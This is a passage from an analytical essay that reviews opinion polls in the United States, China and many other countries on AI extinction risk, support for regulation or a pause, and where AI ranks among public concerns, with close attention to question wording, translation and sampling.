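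Some evidence counts against the first possibility. Surveillance is a sensitive subject in China, yet students ranked it first among AI risks more often than any other. Some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies rather than the police, but frightened respondents would presumably have chosen a safer answer. Four in ten Chinese respondents also told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous.

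Online sampling seems to explain less in China than in India or Nigeria. Edelman puts internet use at 92% of the population in China and 93% in the United States, so an online survey excludes about the same share of people in both countries. People who join panels may still be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and Edelman set quotas for age, gender and region but not for rural residence or education. This could make the Chinese public look somewhat keener on AI than it is, but it is unlikely to account for the 55-point gap with the United States.

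*Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian 2026), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, offers an explanation of why the polls might mislead. In the late 1990s the Chinese state restructured its failing enterprises. More than 24 million workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial northeast, while the southeast coast grew rich. Officials called the change inevitable, and many people concluded that anyone left behind had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that whoever misses this opportunity will miss everything.

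Qian argues that people now see AI as the latest opportunity they must not miss. More than 250,000 paid for basic AI courses in 2023, afraid of becoming obsolete. Someone with that fear could truthfully tell Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, since an opportunity they feel they must take is in a sense beneficial. Qian cites figures showing that 95% are willing to accept AI and 49% expect it to replace jobs, and thinks that many people accept it because they see no other way to cope.

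Edelman found that 85% of trusting respondents feel AI is being forced on them, as Qian would expect. But only 26% of Chinese respondents expected people like them to be left behind, half the American share, which seems to contradict Qian's account. Qian could reply that people who are rushing to keep up usually expect to succeed. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both confidence and fear would then support it. A better test would compare families who went through the layoffs with families who didn't, or the northeast with the southeast coast, but Qian offers no survey that does so.

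In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) begins with the different economic outlooks of young people in the two countries. Easy access to jobs in China can't fully explain the difference, since Qian puts youth unemployment there at close to 17%. Educated Chinese also disagree openly about AI. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes sceptics who think the technology is overhyped and worry about its effects on workers and safety.

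Several of these explanations are probably partly true. How much each one explains matters to advocates because satisfied users might see no reason to limit AI, while people who feel they have no choice might welcome a limit if they thought one were possible. The three in ten respondents who said in the 2023 poll that a pause wouldn't work could include many from the second group.

### How far the Chinese evidence meets the four tests

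The evidence only partly shows whether the Chinese public agrees with AI safety advocates. A substantial minority of Chinese adults consider uncontrolled AI a serious threat to their country, but no evidence shows that most do. The only figure on whether AI threatens humanity comes from students at two universities.

In the CISS survey, loss of control over AI ranks well down a list of security threats. The list leaves out housing, wages and the cost of medical care, so it can't show where AI ranks among everything Chinese people worry about.

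Of the measures advocates propose, only regulation clearly has public support, and China's political setting makes the size of that majority doubtful. About a third of respondents favoured a pause in two unrepresentative samples, both now more than two years old. None of these studies asked about prohibiting superintelligence.

The available surveys don't show whether the Chinese public shares AI safety advocates' goals. Advocates who claim that people everywhere share those goals are therefore guessing about the views of China's 1.4 billion people, although the evidence from China doesn't refute their claim.

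## Whether people believe AI could cause human extinction

Safety advocates differ from most other critics of AI in believing that it might kill everyone, and they fully pass the agreement test only if the public shares that belief. Pollsters have asked about it in several ways, and the share of people who seem to agree with the advocates depends heavily on the question asked.

### One month of American polling

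Two surveys of Americans from April 2023 show how much answers depend on the question asked, since opinion can hardly have changed between them. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens through its online panel from 7 to 11 April. Shortly afterwards, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 adults through the online platform Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population.

| Question | Pollster | Result |
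|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to end the human race? (no time limit) | YouGov | 44% at least somewhat likely, 10% impossible |
| How likely is it in the next 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely |
| How likely is it in the next 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely |
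| Which one cause of extinction is likeliest? | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

Nearly half of Americans in one poll shared the advocates' fear that AI could cause human extinction, while almost none did in another. The two pollsters recruited respondents from different sources, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The results differ partly because Rethink Priorities set deadlines and YouGov did not. YouGov's respondents could have been thinking of extinction thousands of years from now, whereas many advocates fear a catastrophe within years or decades. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which may have attracted people who would have told YouGov "somewhat likely". The figures of 9% and 22% come closest to measuring how many people share advocates' belief, and repeating those two questions would be more useful than publishing another headline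 figure on concern about AI.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. To measure anxiety separately, it asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72% worried only a little or not at all. People can sincerely tell a pollster that extinction concerns them and still rarely think about it.

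Some people might not admit to believing that AI could cause human extinction for fear of seeming unhinged, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to do so within ten years. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that a few people hid their belief or that respondents overestimated how many others shared it, but the result doesn't suggest that many people are hiding it.

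### What YouGov changed

The 46% figure came from YouGov's second poll on the subject that month. In the first, of 20,810 adults, YouGov asked how concerned people were only after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause. The pause question quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics could reasonably suspect that the warning had frightened people into saying they were concerned, and that the questionnaire presupposed the danger.

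YouGov responded by redesigning the poll. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction, and began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause. Respondents could now answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, in which case they skipped the question about concern. The new poll also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. Concern barely changed, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned in the first poll, compared with 18% and 28% in the second.

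This is good evidence that the order of the questions did not create the result. But an advocate can't cite the 46% as the share of Americans who were seriously afraid, because people readily say they are concerned. For example, 25% said they were concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (about two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%).

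Naming a danger seems to create some of the concern about it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned, but 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so at least 23% of respondents must have expressed concern about nuclear extinction without having expressed concern about extinction in general. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Reordering the questions can't remove this effect, because a poll about AI has to mention AI at some point.

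### Choosing the likeliest cause

Making people choose between threats filters out casual concern, but it measures how they rank AI against other threats rather than whether they believe it could cause extinction. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick one of five causes of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last with 4%, behind pandemics at 8%. Chinese students who ranked causes of extinction a year later also put AI last.

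People can fear AI a good deal and still rank another danger above it. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 25% chance of ending humanity and AI has a 20% chance is more alarmed about AI than many safety advocates, but would still choose nuclear war as the greater danger. The 4% counts only those who think AI is the worst danger, and advocates do not need the public to believe that. In its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety asked for AI to rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them.

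In a newer survey, from August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 American citizens choose up to three of eleven possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and "robots / artificial intelligence" (16%), while 2% chose alien invasion.

When people could choose only a limited number of dangers, the share naming AI fell far more than the share naming nuclear war. Nuclear weapons went from 66% in the 2023 question about concern to 55%, while AI went from 46% to 16%. The surveys are more than two years apart, so the comparison is rough, but many people who are concerned about AI seem to be more concerned about other dangers.

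The share of respondents naming AI rose from 4% in the earlier survey to 16% in 2025, at least partly because they could choose up to three causes instead of one. Respondents who gave an answer in 2025 chose 2.3 causes each on average, and AI received about 8% of all their choices. That is still twice the earlier figure, although second and third choices tend to go to less obvious threats. Fear of AI may have grown, but the two surveys are weak evidence of it.

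AI's rank also depends on what else people fear. In the 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. Respondents had three choices, and more than half of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. A Democrat who fears both climate change and AI could have used all three choices on climate change and other threats, leaving none for AI.

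Before 2025, Rethink Priorities also found that about 9% of Britons named AI as a possible cause of human extinction without being shown a list. This does not conflict with the 4% of Americans who chose AI as their only answer, because people answering an open question may mention several dangers. Both figures suggest that few people in either country thought of AI first when they thought about human extinction.

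Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Their most common fears about AI, ahead of extinction, were losing jobs to it (64%) and cognitive dependency, meaning reliance on AI to do one's thinking (56%).

### American concern since 2023

The share of Americans who say they are concerned about extinction seems to have fallen after 2023 and then risen. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The question was worded almost the same way as in 2023, so a year and a half of warnings had apparently not increased concern.

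YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026 that AI could end humanity, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates have become much less concerned, the public as a whole must be more concerned than it was in 2023.

The rise in fear of extinction partly helps and partly hurts advocates' claim to speak for the public. The endorsement reading relies on majorities that cross party lines. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to fear extinction, but the gap between them is now 17 points. A smaller rise spread across both groups would have better supported the claim to speak for the whole public.

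YouGov has also asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. Forty-one per cent were concerned and 45% were not. Democrats were again more concerned than Republicans. Eighty-four per cent of people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

The largest figures come from September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both appeared on the 16th and may well describe the same poll. The Express Tribune reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. "Terrified" is a strong word for this finding, since many respondents might think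 AI could destroy humanity without worrying much about it.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. Some of the difference from YouGov's figures probably comes from the wording, since a potential threat to survival is milder than the end of the human race. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. Advocates also worry about misuse, but people who mainly fear misuse have a different danger in mind from loss of control.

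These polls were also taken at an unusual time. The Express Tribune noted that its poll followed warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings in Britain. Concern fell between 2023 and 2024, and it could fall again when AI is in the news less.

### Nine countries in 2026

The broadest comparison between countries comes from a study of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries through Ipsos's online panels between late January and early March 2026, with samples matched to the adult internet-using population on gender, age and region. The survey included four statements about AI's risks to find out how general attitudes to AI affect support for its military use. One was "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats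 to humanity", which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Country | Mean rating | People who gave a rating | Smallest possible share who agreed | Key words in the local version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 898 | 55% | could, existential |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 902 | 53% | could, existential |
| United States | 5.59 | 894 | 53% | could, existential |
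| Finland | 5.54 | 925 | 51% | could, existential |
| Spain | 5.40 | 944 | 47% | could, existential |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 947 | 44% | could, survival |
| Germany | 5.03 | 903 | 34% | will, existential |
| China | 4.89 | 945 | 30% | could, survival |
| Italy | 4.85 | 872 | 28% | could, survival |

Jungherr and colleagues published means rather than percentages, but a mean sets a lower limit on the share of people who agreed. For a given mean, the share who chose a rating above the midpoint of 4 is smallest if all of them chose 7 and everyone else chose 4. If a share *p* agreed, the mean would then be 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. In Britain the mean was 5.60, so *p* must be at least 1.60 ÷ 3, or 53%. Real answers vary more than this, so the true shares are almost certainly higher. In France, Britain, the United States and Finland, a majority of those who gave a rating must have agreed.

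For advocates, this is the best evidence of agreement outside America, and respondents were not simply agreeing with every statement. On the same questionnaire, British respondents gave 5.60 to the statement that AI could pose existential threats, but only 4.24 to the statement that AI will help humanity address such threats more successfully. In all of the nine countries except Germany and Italy, people also agreed more strongly about the existential threat than about any of the other three risks (unemployment, losing control over our lives and the manipulation of voters).

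However, the statement is easy to accept because it is about what "unchecked" AI "could" do. A person might agree with it while believing that governments will keep AI in check and that the danger is remote. Agreeing is closer to saying that extinction is possible than to saying that it is likely.

The translations make the ranking of countries doubtful. The researchers wrote the questionnaire in German, and Ipsos translated it into English and then from English into the other languages. The German version says uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat. The Italian and the two Chinese versions refer to threats to human survival, which is blunter than "existential", a word some people may take to mean only "very serious".

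The five publics that read both "could" and "existential" have the five highest means. If the means were unrelated to the wording, this split would occur by chance once in 126 times. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence because the pattern was noticed after the fact, and culture or politics could also explain the differences between these countries. Still, it would be rash to conclude that Germans and Italians fear extinction less than the French do, because the French rated a different sentence.

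At least 30% of the Chinese adults who gave a rating agreed with the statement about unchecked AI, while 17% of Corvino and Li's students, a much narrower group, agreed that AI could threaten the human race. The word "unchecked" may account for some of the difference, since the students were not asked to imagine AI without controls. China was the only one of the nine countries where people agreed more strongly that AI would help humanity with existential threats (5.14) than that it could pose one.

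Respondents also rated a separate statement, that we risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over more decisions. This is milder than what advocates mean by loss of control, because a bank's software could make decisions that shape a person's life while the bank still controlled the software. Mean agreement ranged from 4.20 in China, just above the midpoint, to 5.34 in Britain. Finns were among those who agreed most about existential threats, but their mean for this statement was only 4.74, so the two worries do not always go together.

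After controlling for other attitudes, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who rated the four risks higher were somewhat more supportive of military AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, belief in the danger can lead people to want their own country to have the technology, which is not the conclusion advocates hope they will draw.

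### Expectations about AI's power

Advocates and the public may disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction partly because they disagree about how powerful it will become. People who expect AI to remain a tool for office work have little reason to think it could cause extinction.

Anthropic measured a similar gap in August 2026 by putting mostly the same questions to American adults and its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the sample contained 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, and that the two groups gave similar accounts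 of what AI can do today.

Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The researchers infer that the two groups have similar views of how the labour market works but differ in what they expect AI to be able to do.

Fear of extinction might work in the same way. People who came to share the advocates' forecasts would also share their fear, and an advocate could claim to speak for what the public would think if it knew what was coming. This is the trustee's argument with an added prediction that pollsters could test. Sacher and colleagues' survey makes the idea plausible but doesn't test it, because they published no result on extinction.

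Older results count partly against the advocates' claim. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, but only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. So at least 45% thought AI was at least moderately likely to surpass us, but not to cause extinction in that time. Some of them may have thought superintelligence was more than 50 years away. The rest accepted the advocates' premise but rejected their conclusion, and faster progress alone might not change their minds.

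Describing AI as powerful seems to make people more pessimistic about it. In early 2023, pollsters at Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine something hostile, though the two surveys also offered different answer options.

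Many Americans expect little further progress in AI. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better, and 28% thought it would be in ten years. For creating software, the share rose from 34% to 37%. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, unless people think AI could make one great discovery and still be a worse scientist than most. Answers to questions about AI's power evidently depend on wording as much as answers to questions about extinction do.

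People who often use AI or say they know a great deal about it are also more likely to fear that it could cause human extinction. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were no more concerned than non-users about nuclear weapons, so they were not just more anxious in general. In the late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

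General worry about AI is lower among frequent users and higher among older people, but fear of extinction shows the reverse pattern. In a YouGov survey, 60% of Americans under 30 said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. Younger people use AI more, so age may explain part of the difference between users and non-users. The people who are uneasy about AI are often not the ones who fear extinction, so advocates who add the two groups together will overstate how many share their view.

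### The publics these surveys leave out

None of the surveys in this comparison that asked the public about extinction covered a country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The nine countries in the military AI study contain roughly a quarter of the world's people, and about two-thirds of them live in China. Jungherr and colleagues say that their sample does not represent global opinion on military AI.

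An advocate can truthfully say that most of the Americans, Britons, French and Finns who rated the statement agreed that unchecked AI could threaten humanity. But Aguirre's claim about humanity also covers Indians, Nigerians and Brazilians, and these surveys can't show whether they fear extinction. For the same reason, the surveys can't support critics who call extinction a Western worry.

Many Asian and African publics are hopeful about AI, but people can be hopeful about it and still see it as an existential threat. Taiwanese respondents were more optimistic about AI's benefits than any of the Western publics in the study, yet their agreement that AI poses existential threats was nearly as strong as Spaniards'.

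Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* comes closest to a worldwide record, in people's own words, of what they fear. The company invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to an interview conducted by AI, and heard from people in 159 countries and 70 languages. They included a Nigerian entrepreneur who lived "hand to mouth" and hoped AI would help, and a South Korean engineer who pointed out that humanity has never dealt with anything smarter than itself. But all the participants used Claude and chose to respond, so the interviews can't show how common any fear is in Nigeria or South Korea.

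Pollsters who take the extinction question to new countries will need to account for religious belief. In YouGov's 2023 redesign, 62% of Americans said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In more religious countries, some people may answer any question about the end of humanity according to their faith, so a high figure for AI might have little to do with AI. Asking about several causes side by side, as YouGov did, would show whether people fear AI more than they fear the end of the world in general.

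## Where AI ranks among people's concerns

A survey respondent can sincerely rate AI, climate change, crime and a future pandemic as very serious, but can rank only one of them first. The priority test therefore requires a ranking, or at least ratings of AI and other problems on the same scale.

A priority is something a government deals with before other things, because its money and time are limited. Advocates who claim to voice the public's priorities are claiming that the public also wants AI dealt with before most other issues.

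People could rank AI low among their concerns and still support the advocates' policies. Hardly anyone would name lift safety as one of their country's biggest problems, yet most people would be angry if the government abolished lift inspections. They might feel the same way about safety tests for AI. If so, advocates could fairly say that the public wants the tests, but not that it considers AI urgent.

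Advocates who campaign on extinction can claim to speak for the public only if people rank AI high among national or global problems and also rank catastrophe high among the harms they expect from AI. The first ranking isn't enough, because a voter might put AI first because they fear losing their job.

### AI against other issues

The best result for advocates comes from Public First, a British research firm that polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson, June 2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The result wasn't just Western, since the countries included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam.

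A year earlier, the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) had found almost the opposite. In its survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents rated AI as less of a problem today than any other issue on the list. This low rank is part of Trippenbach and colleagues' case for campaigning on jobs and children instead of extinction.

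The difference in countries is unlikely to explain the gap. Public First polled all five of the Seismic Foundation's countries, and Zhang and Johnson report that people in rich countries were generally the most pessimistic about AI. Public First also polled Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, where people were the most hopeful. Including them should have pushed AI down the list of concerns if hopeful people are less likely to rank AI as a concern, which may not be true everywhere. Public First's rankings for the five shared countries would show whether the difference in countries explains the gap.

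Opinion did change between the two surveys, at least in the United States. Public First has asked Americans every year since 2024 whether AI will make society better or worse. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026, Politico) reports that 40% said better and 36% worse in 2025, but only 31% said better and 40% worse in 2026. Americans aged 18 to 24 swung furthest, from a four-point lead for "better" to a 13-point lead for "worse", and young people in Britain shifted similarly. Singaporeans and Indians remained hopeful.

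### The Munich Security Index

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) largely repeats the questions of earlier editions, which helps show how much AI's rank has risen. In November 2025 the consultancy Kekst CNC surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of 11 countries: the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) plus Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Respondents assessed 32 risks to their own country, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". The table gives the ranks of AI and some of the other risks.

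| Risk | Rank in the G7 | Rank in Brazil, China, India and South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 8 |
| Disinformation campaigns from enemies | 3 | 7 |
| Climate change | 6 | 1 |
| Mass migration because of war or climate change | 10 | 19 |
| Divisions among major powers | 15 | 12 |
| Autonomous robots and AI | 17 | 18 |
| Energy supply disruption | 20 | 17 |

AI ranks in the middle of the list in both groups. Relative to other risks, it matters about as much in the four large middle-income countries as in the rich ones, which supports the advocates on how widely the concern is shared. However, Brazilians and South Africans spread their scores more widely than Chinese and Indian respondents, so they probably have more influence on the joint ranking. Chinese respondents gave none of the 32 risks a score above 38 out of 100, whereas Brazilians gave their top risk 78. The conference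 warns that people in autocracies may not feel free to answer honestly.

AI has climbed quickly in the G7, where it ranked 29th of 31 risks in 2021. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025), based on interviews from November 2024, ranked it 22nd of 33, and by November 2025 it had risen another five places. In the other four countries, it slipped from 17th to 18th over that year. Timing therefore explains some of the gap between the Seismic Foundation's and Public First's results, but a rise of five places would not take AI from the bottom of one list to above immigration on another. In the G7, migration ranked seven places above AI in November 2025.

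People surveyed for the index don't have to choose between risks. Germany's 75 for cyberattacks is a score out of 100, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* (2026) reported it as the percentage of Germans who had identified cyberattacks as one of their nation's most serious risks. The pollsters calculate the score by giving equal weight to five answers: how great the risk is overall, whether it is growing, how much damage it would do, how soon it might happen and how unprepared the country is.

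Giving equal weight to how soon a risk might happen lowers the ranking of distant dangers. Suppose a respondent thinks an AI disaster would do the maximum damage, which scores 10, but doesn't expect one for 20 years, which scores about 4. The same person expects cyberattacks now, which scores 10, and rates their damage at 6. If the other three answers are identical, cyberattacks score higher, by 16 points to 14, even though this person thinks an AI disaster would be far worse. Many advocates expect a catastrophe sooner than that, but people who share their fear and expect the disaster later would lower AI's ranking.

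The index also lists cyberattacks and disinformation separately, and AI can make both worse. Someone who worries about fake videos of politicians might score disinformation high and AI low. AI's rank would then understate overall worry about AI, though it wouldn't hide much fear of extinction.

### Today's problems and the next five years

Public First and the Seismic Foundation probably got different results mainly because their questions covered different periods. Public First asked about the next five years, while the Seismic Foundation asked how much of a problem each issue is today. Someone who has never been harmed by AI can believe both that it isn't much of a problem now and that it will be a large one by 2031.

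Experts' answers change in the same way. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts and leaders ranked 33 risks over a short and a long period, and harm from AI rose more places than any other risk from the short-term ranking to the long-term one. These respondents aren't the general public, but looking further ahead could easily have the same effect on other people.

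Neither period is clearly right for judging advocates. Most of them warn about systems that companies haven't built yet, so a question about today's problems nearly guarantees that their fears will rank low. People sometimes want a government to act early on a future problem, but they may still expect it to finish with today's problems first, and Public First's question doesn't rule that out. A pollster could use the same list of issues to ask half of a sample about today and the other half about the next five years, then ask everyone what the government should spend its time on this year.

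The percentage also depends on how long the list is and how many issues people can pick. If people picked three issues at random from a list of 15, each issue would get 20%. If they picked five, each would get 33%. "Just over a third" could therefore be impressive or mediocre. Zhang and Johnson name three issues that ranked below AI, which is more informative than the percentage, but they don't say which ranked above it.

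"AI development" is also a broad label. Public First's poll asked about the race between China and the United States, and in 11 of the 15 countries more people saw China as the leader. An American who puts AI development among their top concerns may be afraid that the United States will lose, and might want faster development. Others may choose it simply because they think AI is important, and most respondents considered AI the most important technology in the world.

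Public First's result is still good news for advocates, since AI can now compete with immigration on at least some lists. They can fairly say that many people in a wide range of countries consider AI one of the main issues of the next five years, but not yet that people want their governments to put it first.

### Young people in 33 markets

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* has wider coverage than either poll, but it reports results only for Generation Z, the youngest adults. GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people of all ages online in July and August 2025, asking how serious they thought each problem was on a list of possible global problems that included "the dangers of artificial intelligence".

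| Share of Generation Z who call AI's dangers "very serious" | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| 39–40% | India, United States, Indonesia, South Africa |
| 33–34% | Kenya, Australia, Mexico |
| 28–31% | Poland, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, Singapore, Argentina, Colombia, Peru, Nigeria |
| 23–27% | Canada, Türkiye, Egypt, Germany, Brazil |
| 18–21% | South Korea, Portugal, Spain, Morocco, Vietnam, Hong Kong, France, Sweden |
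| 12–16% | Netherlands, China, Italy, Thailand, Japan |

Young Indians, Indonesians and South Africans are as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious, and about twice as likely as young people in France or Sweden. Indonesians were also among the most excited about AI products in the Ipsos surveys. Kenya ranks above Germany on the list, which is further evidence against some critics' claim that concern about AI is a Western preoccupation.

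The figures are less helpful on how AI ranks among people's concerns. No country had a majority of young people choosing "very serious", and the median was 27%. GlobeScan asked about other problems on the same scale, but its comparison ranks countries, not problems. If 70% of young Indians called pollution and corruption very serious, AI, at 40%, would be well down their list. In Japan, AI's 12% could in principle be one of the highest figures for any problem, though that seems unlikely.

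GlobeScan's samples average fewer than 1,000 people per market, and Generation Z is only part of each, so a gap of a few points between countries may be due to chance. The samples are also online, which matters most in countries such as Kenya and India. The word "dangers" could mean anything from cheating in exams to extinction, so the answers don't show which dangers these young people had in mind.

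### Catastrophe against AI's other harms

People usually rank catastrophe below more familiar harms from AI. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, job loss and dependence on AI both ranked above extinction. People in most of the countries Lippert covers expect AI to reduce jobs. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that Australians' top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, the same as six months earlier. The campaign wants stronger rules on AI and had no obvious reason to play down fears beyond these.

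Morning Consult, an American polling company, gives a more detailed comparison. On 6 May 2026 it asked 1,048 American adults whether they agreed with 16 critical statements about US AI companies. The table shows some of the results, taken from *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026).

| Statement about US AI companies | Agree |
|---|---|
| People have used their products to spread misinformation or fake content | 39% |
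| Their products threaten people's jobs | 38% |
| They collect and misuse personal data | 33% |
| They are moving too fast | 31% |
| People are developing unhealthy relationships with their products | 31% |
| Their products threaten the broader economy | 20% |
| There is a real risk their products will cause the end of human civilisation | 20% |

The statement about the end of civilisation tied for last place. Comparing it with the statement about misinformation isn't quite fair, because misinformation has already happened, while the end of civilisation is a prediction. Respondents also had to accept that the risk was "real", which may help explain why the figure is so much lower than in polls on whether AI could destroy humanity.

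Counting how many people agree with each statement also doesn't show how much each harm matters to them. Someone who agrees that AI threatens jobs may consider that a minor problem, but someone who sees a real risk to civilisation could hardly consider it minor. Advocates can truthfully say that a large minority of Americans share their fear, since one in five American adults is more than 50 million people. The table doesn't show how that minority would vote.

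How people rank the everyday harms depends on the question. When Morning Consult asked the same Americans what effect AI would have over the next five years, they were most pessimistic about privacy, where the share expecting a negative effect exceeded the share expecting a positive one by 24 points. Democracy and elections came next, at 16 points, followed by children and young people at 14. Job opportunities "for people like you" came sixth, at 8 points, although jobs had been nearly the most common complaint about AI companies. That could be because people worry more about others' jobs than their own, as YouGov found in nine countries. So an advocate who switched from extinction to jobs to match the public's priorities might choose the wrong everyday harm.

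The Seismic Foundation found that people expected AI to make life worse in personal ways, for example by damaging their relationships. They expected it to do more good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention than in any other area. But many safety advocates fear that AI will help someone create a deadly virus. Respondents may not have heard of this danger, or may have taken "pandemic prevention" to mean help with the next COVID-19, which AI could plausibly provide even if it also made attacks easier. Either way, these answers give advocates little support on one of the catastrophes they warn about most.

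Public First's poll is the main evidence on the other side. Zhang and Johnson list loss of human control over advanced AI among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". If they raised these scenarios unprompted, that is stronger evidence of concern than agreement with a pollster's statement about extinction.

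"Many" is hard to interpret without a percentage. Taking control could also mean different things to different people. One might imagine a superintelligence that overpowers governments, and another a computer that rejects loan applications with nobody to appeal to. Dahlkamp reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job losses topped the concerns of Public First's American respondents, much as they did for Morning Consult. Either people outside America worry more about loss of control, or people are more likely to mention it when describing their fears than when choosing the worst one. Researchers could find out by sorting the descriptions by who or what takes control and counting them in each country.

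### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. If they are right, advocates are changing the public's priorities while claiming to speak for the public, which is a more serious problem than having different priorities.

An article in The Wire Science asked why the people who build AI and profit from it were leading the calls to focus on existential risk. One answer it gave was that pointing to a hypothetical threat demands much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm they already cause. This argument about motives applies more to company executives than to groups such as PauseAI, which have no AI products to protect. But even sincere warnings could distract people from existing harm.

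*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or stressed its benefits. They then answered questions about both the catastrophic and the immediate risks.

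Reading the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but left their concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, about the same. This suggests that extinction warnings don't crowd out other worries. In all groups, people worried more about present harms than about existential risk. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones, and Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

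The researchers don't seem to have been looking for a result that would please safety advocates. Hoes's summary called existential risk "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that takes the risk seriously, objects to the phrase but argues that any bias Hoes had would have favored the opposite result, which makes the finding more believable.

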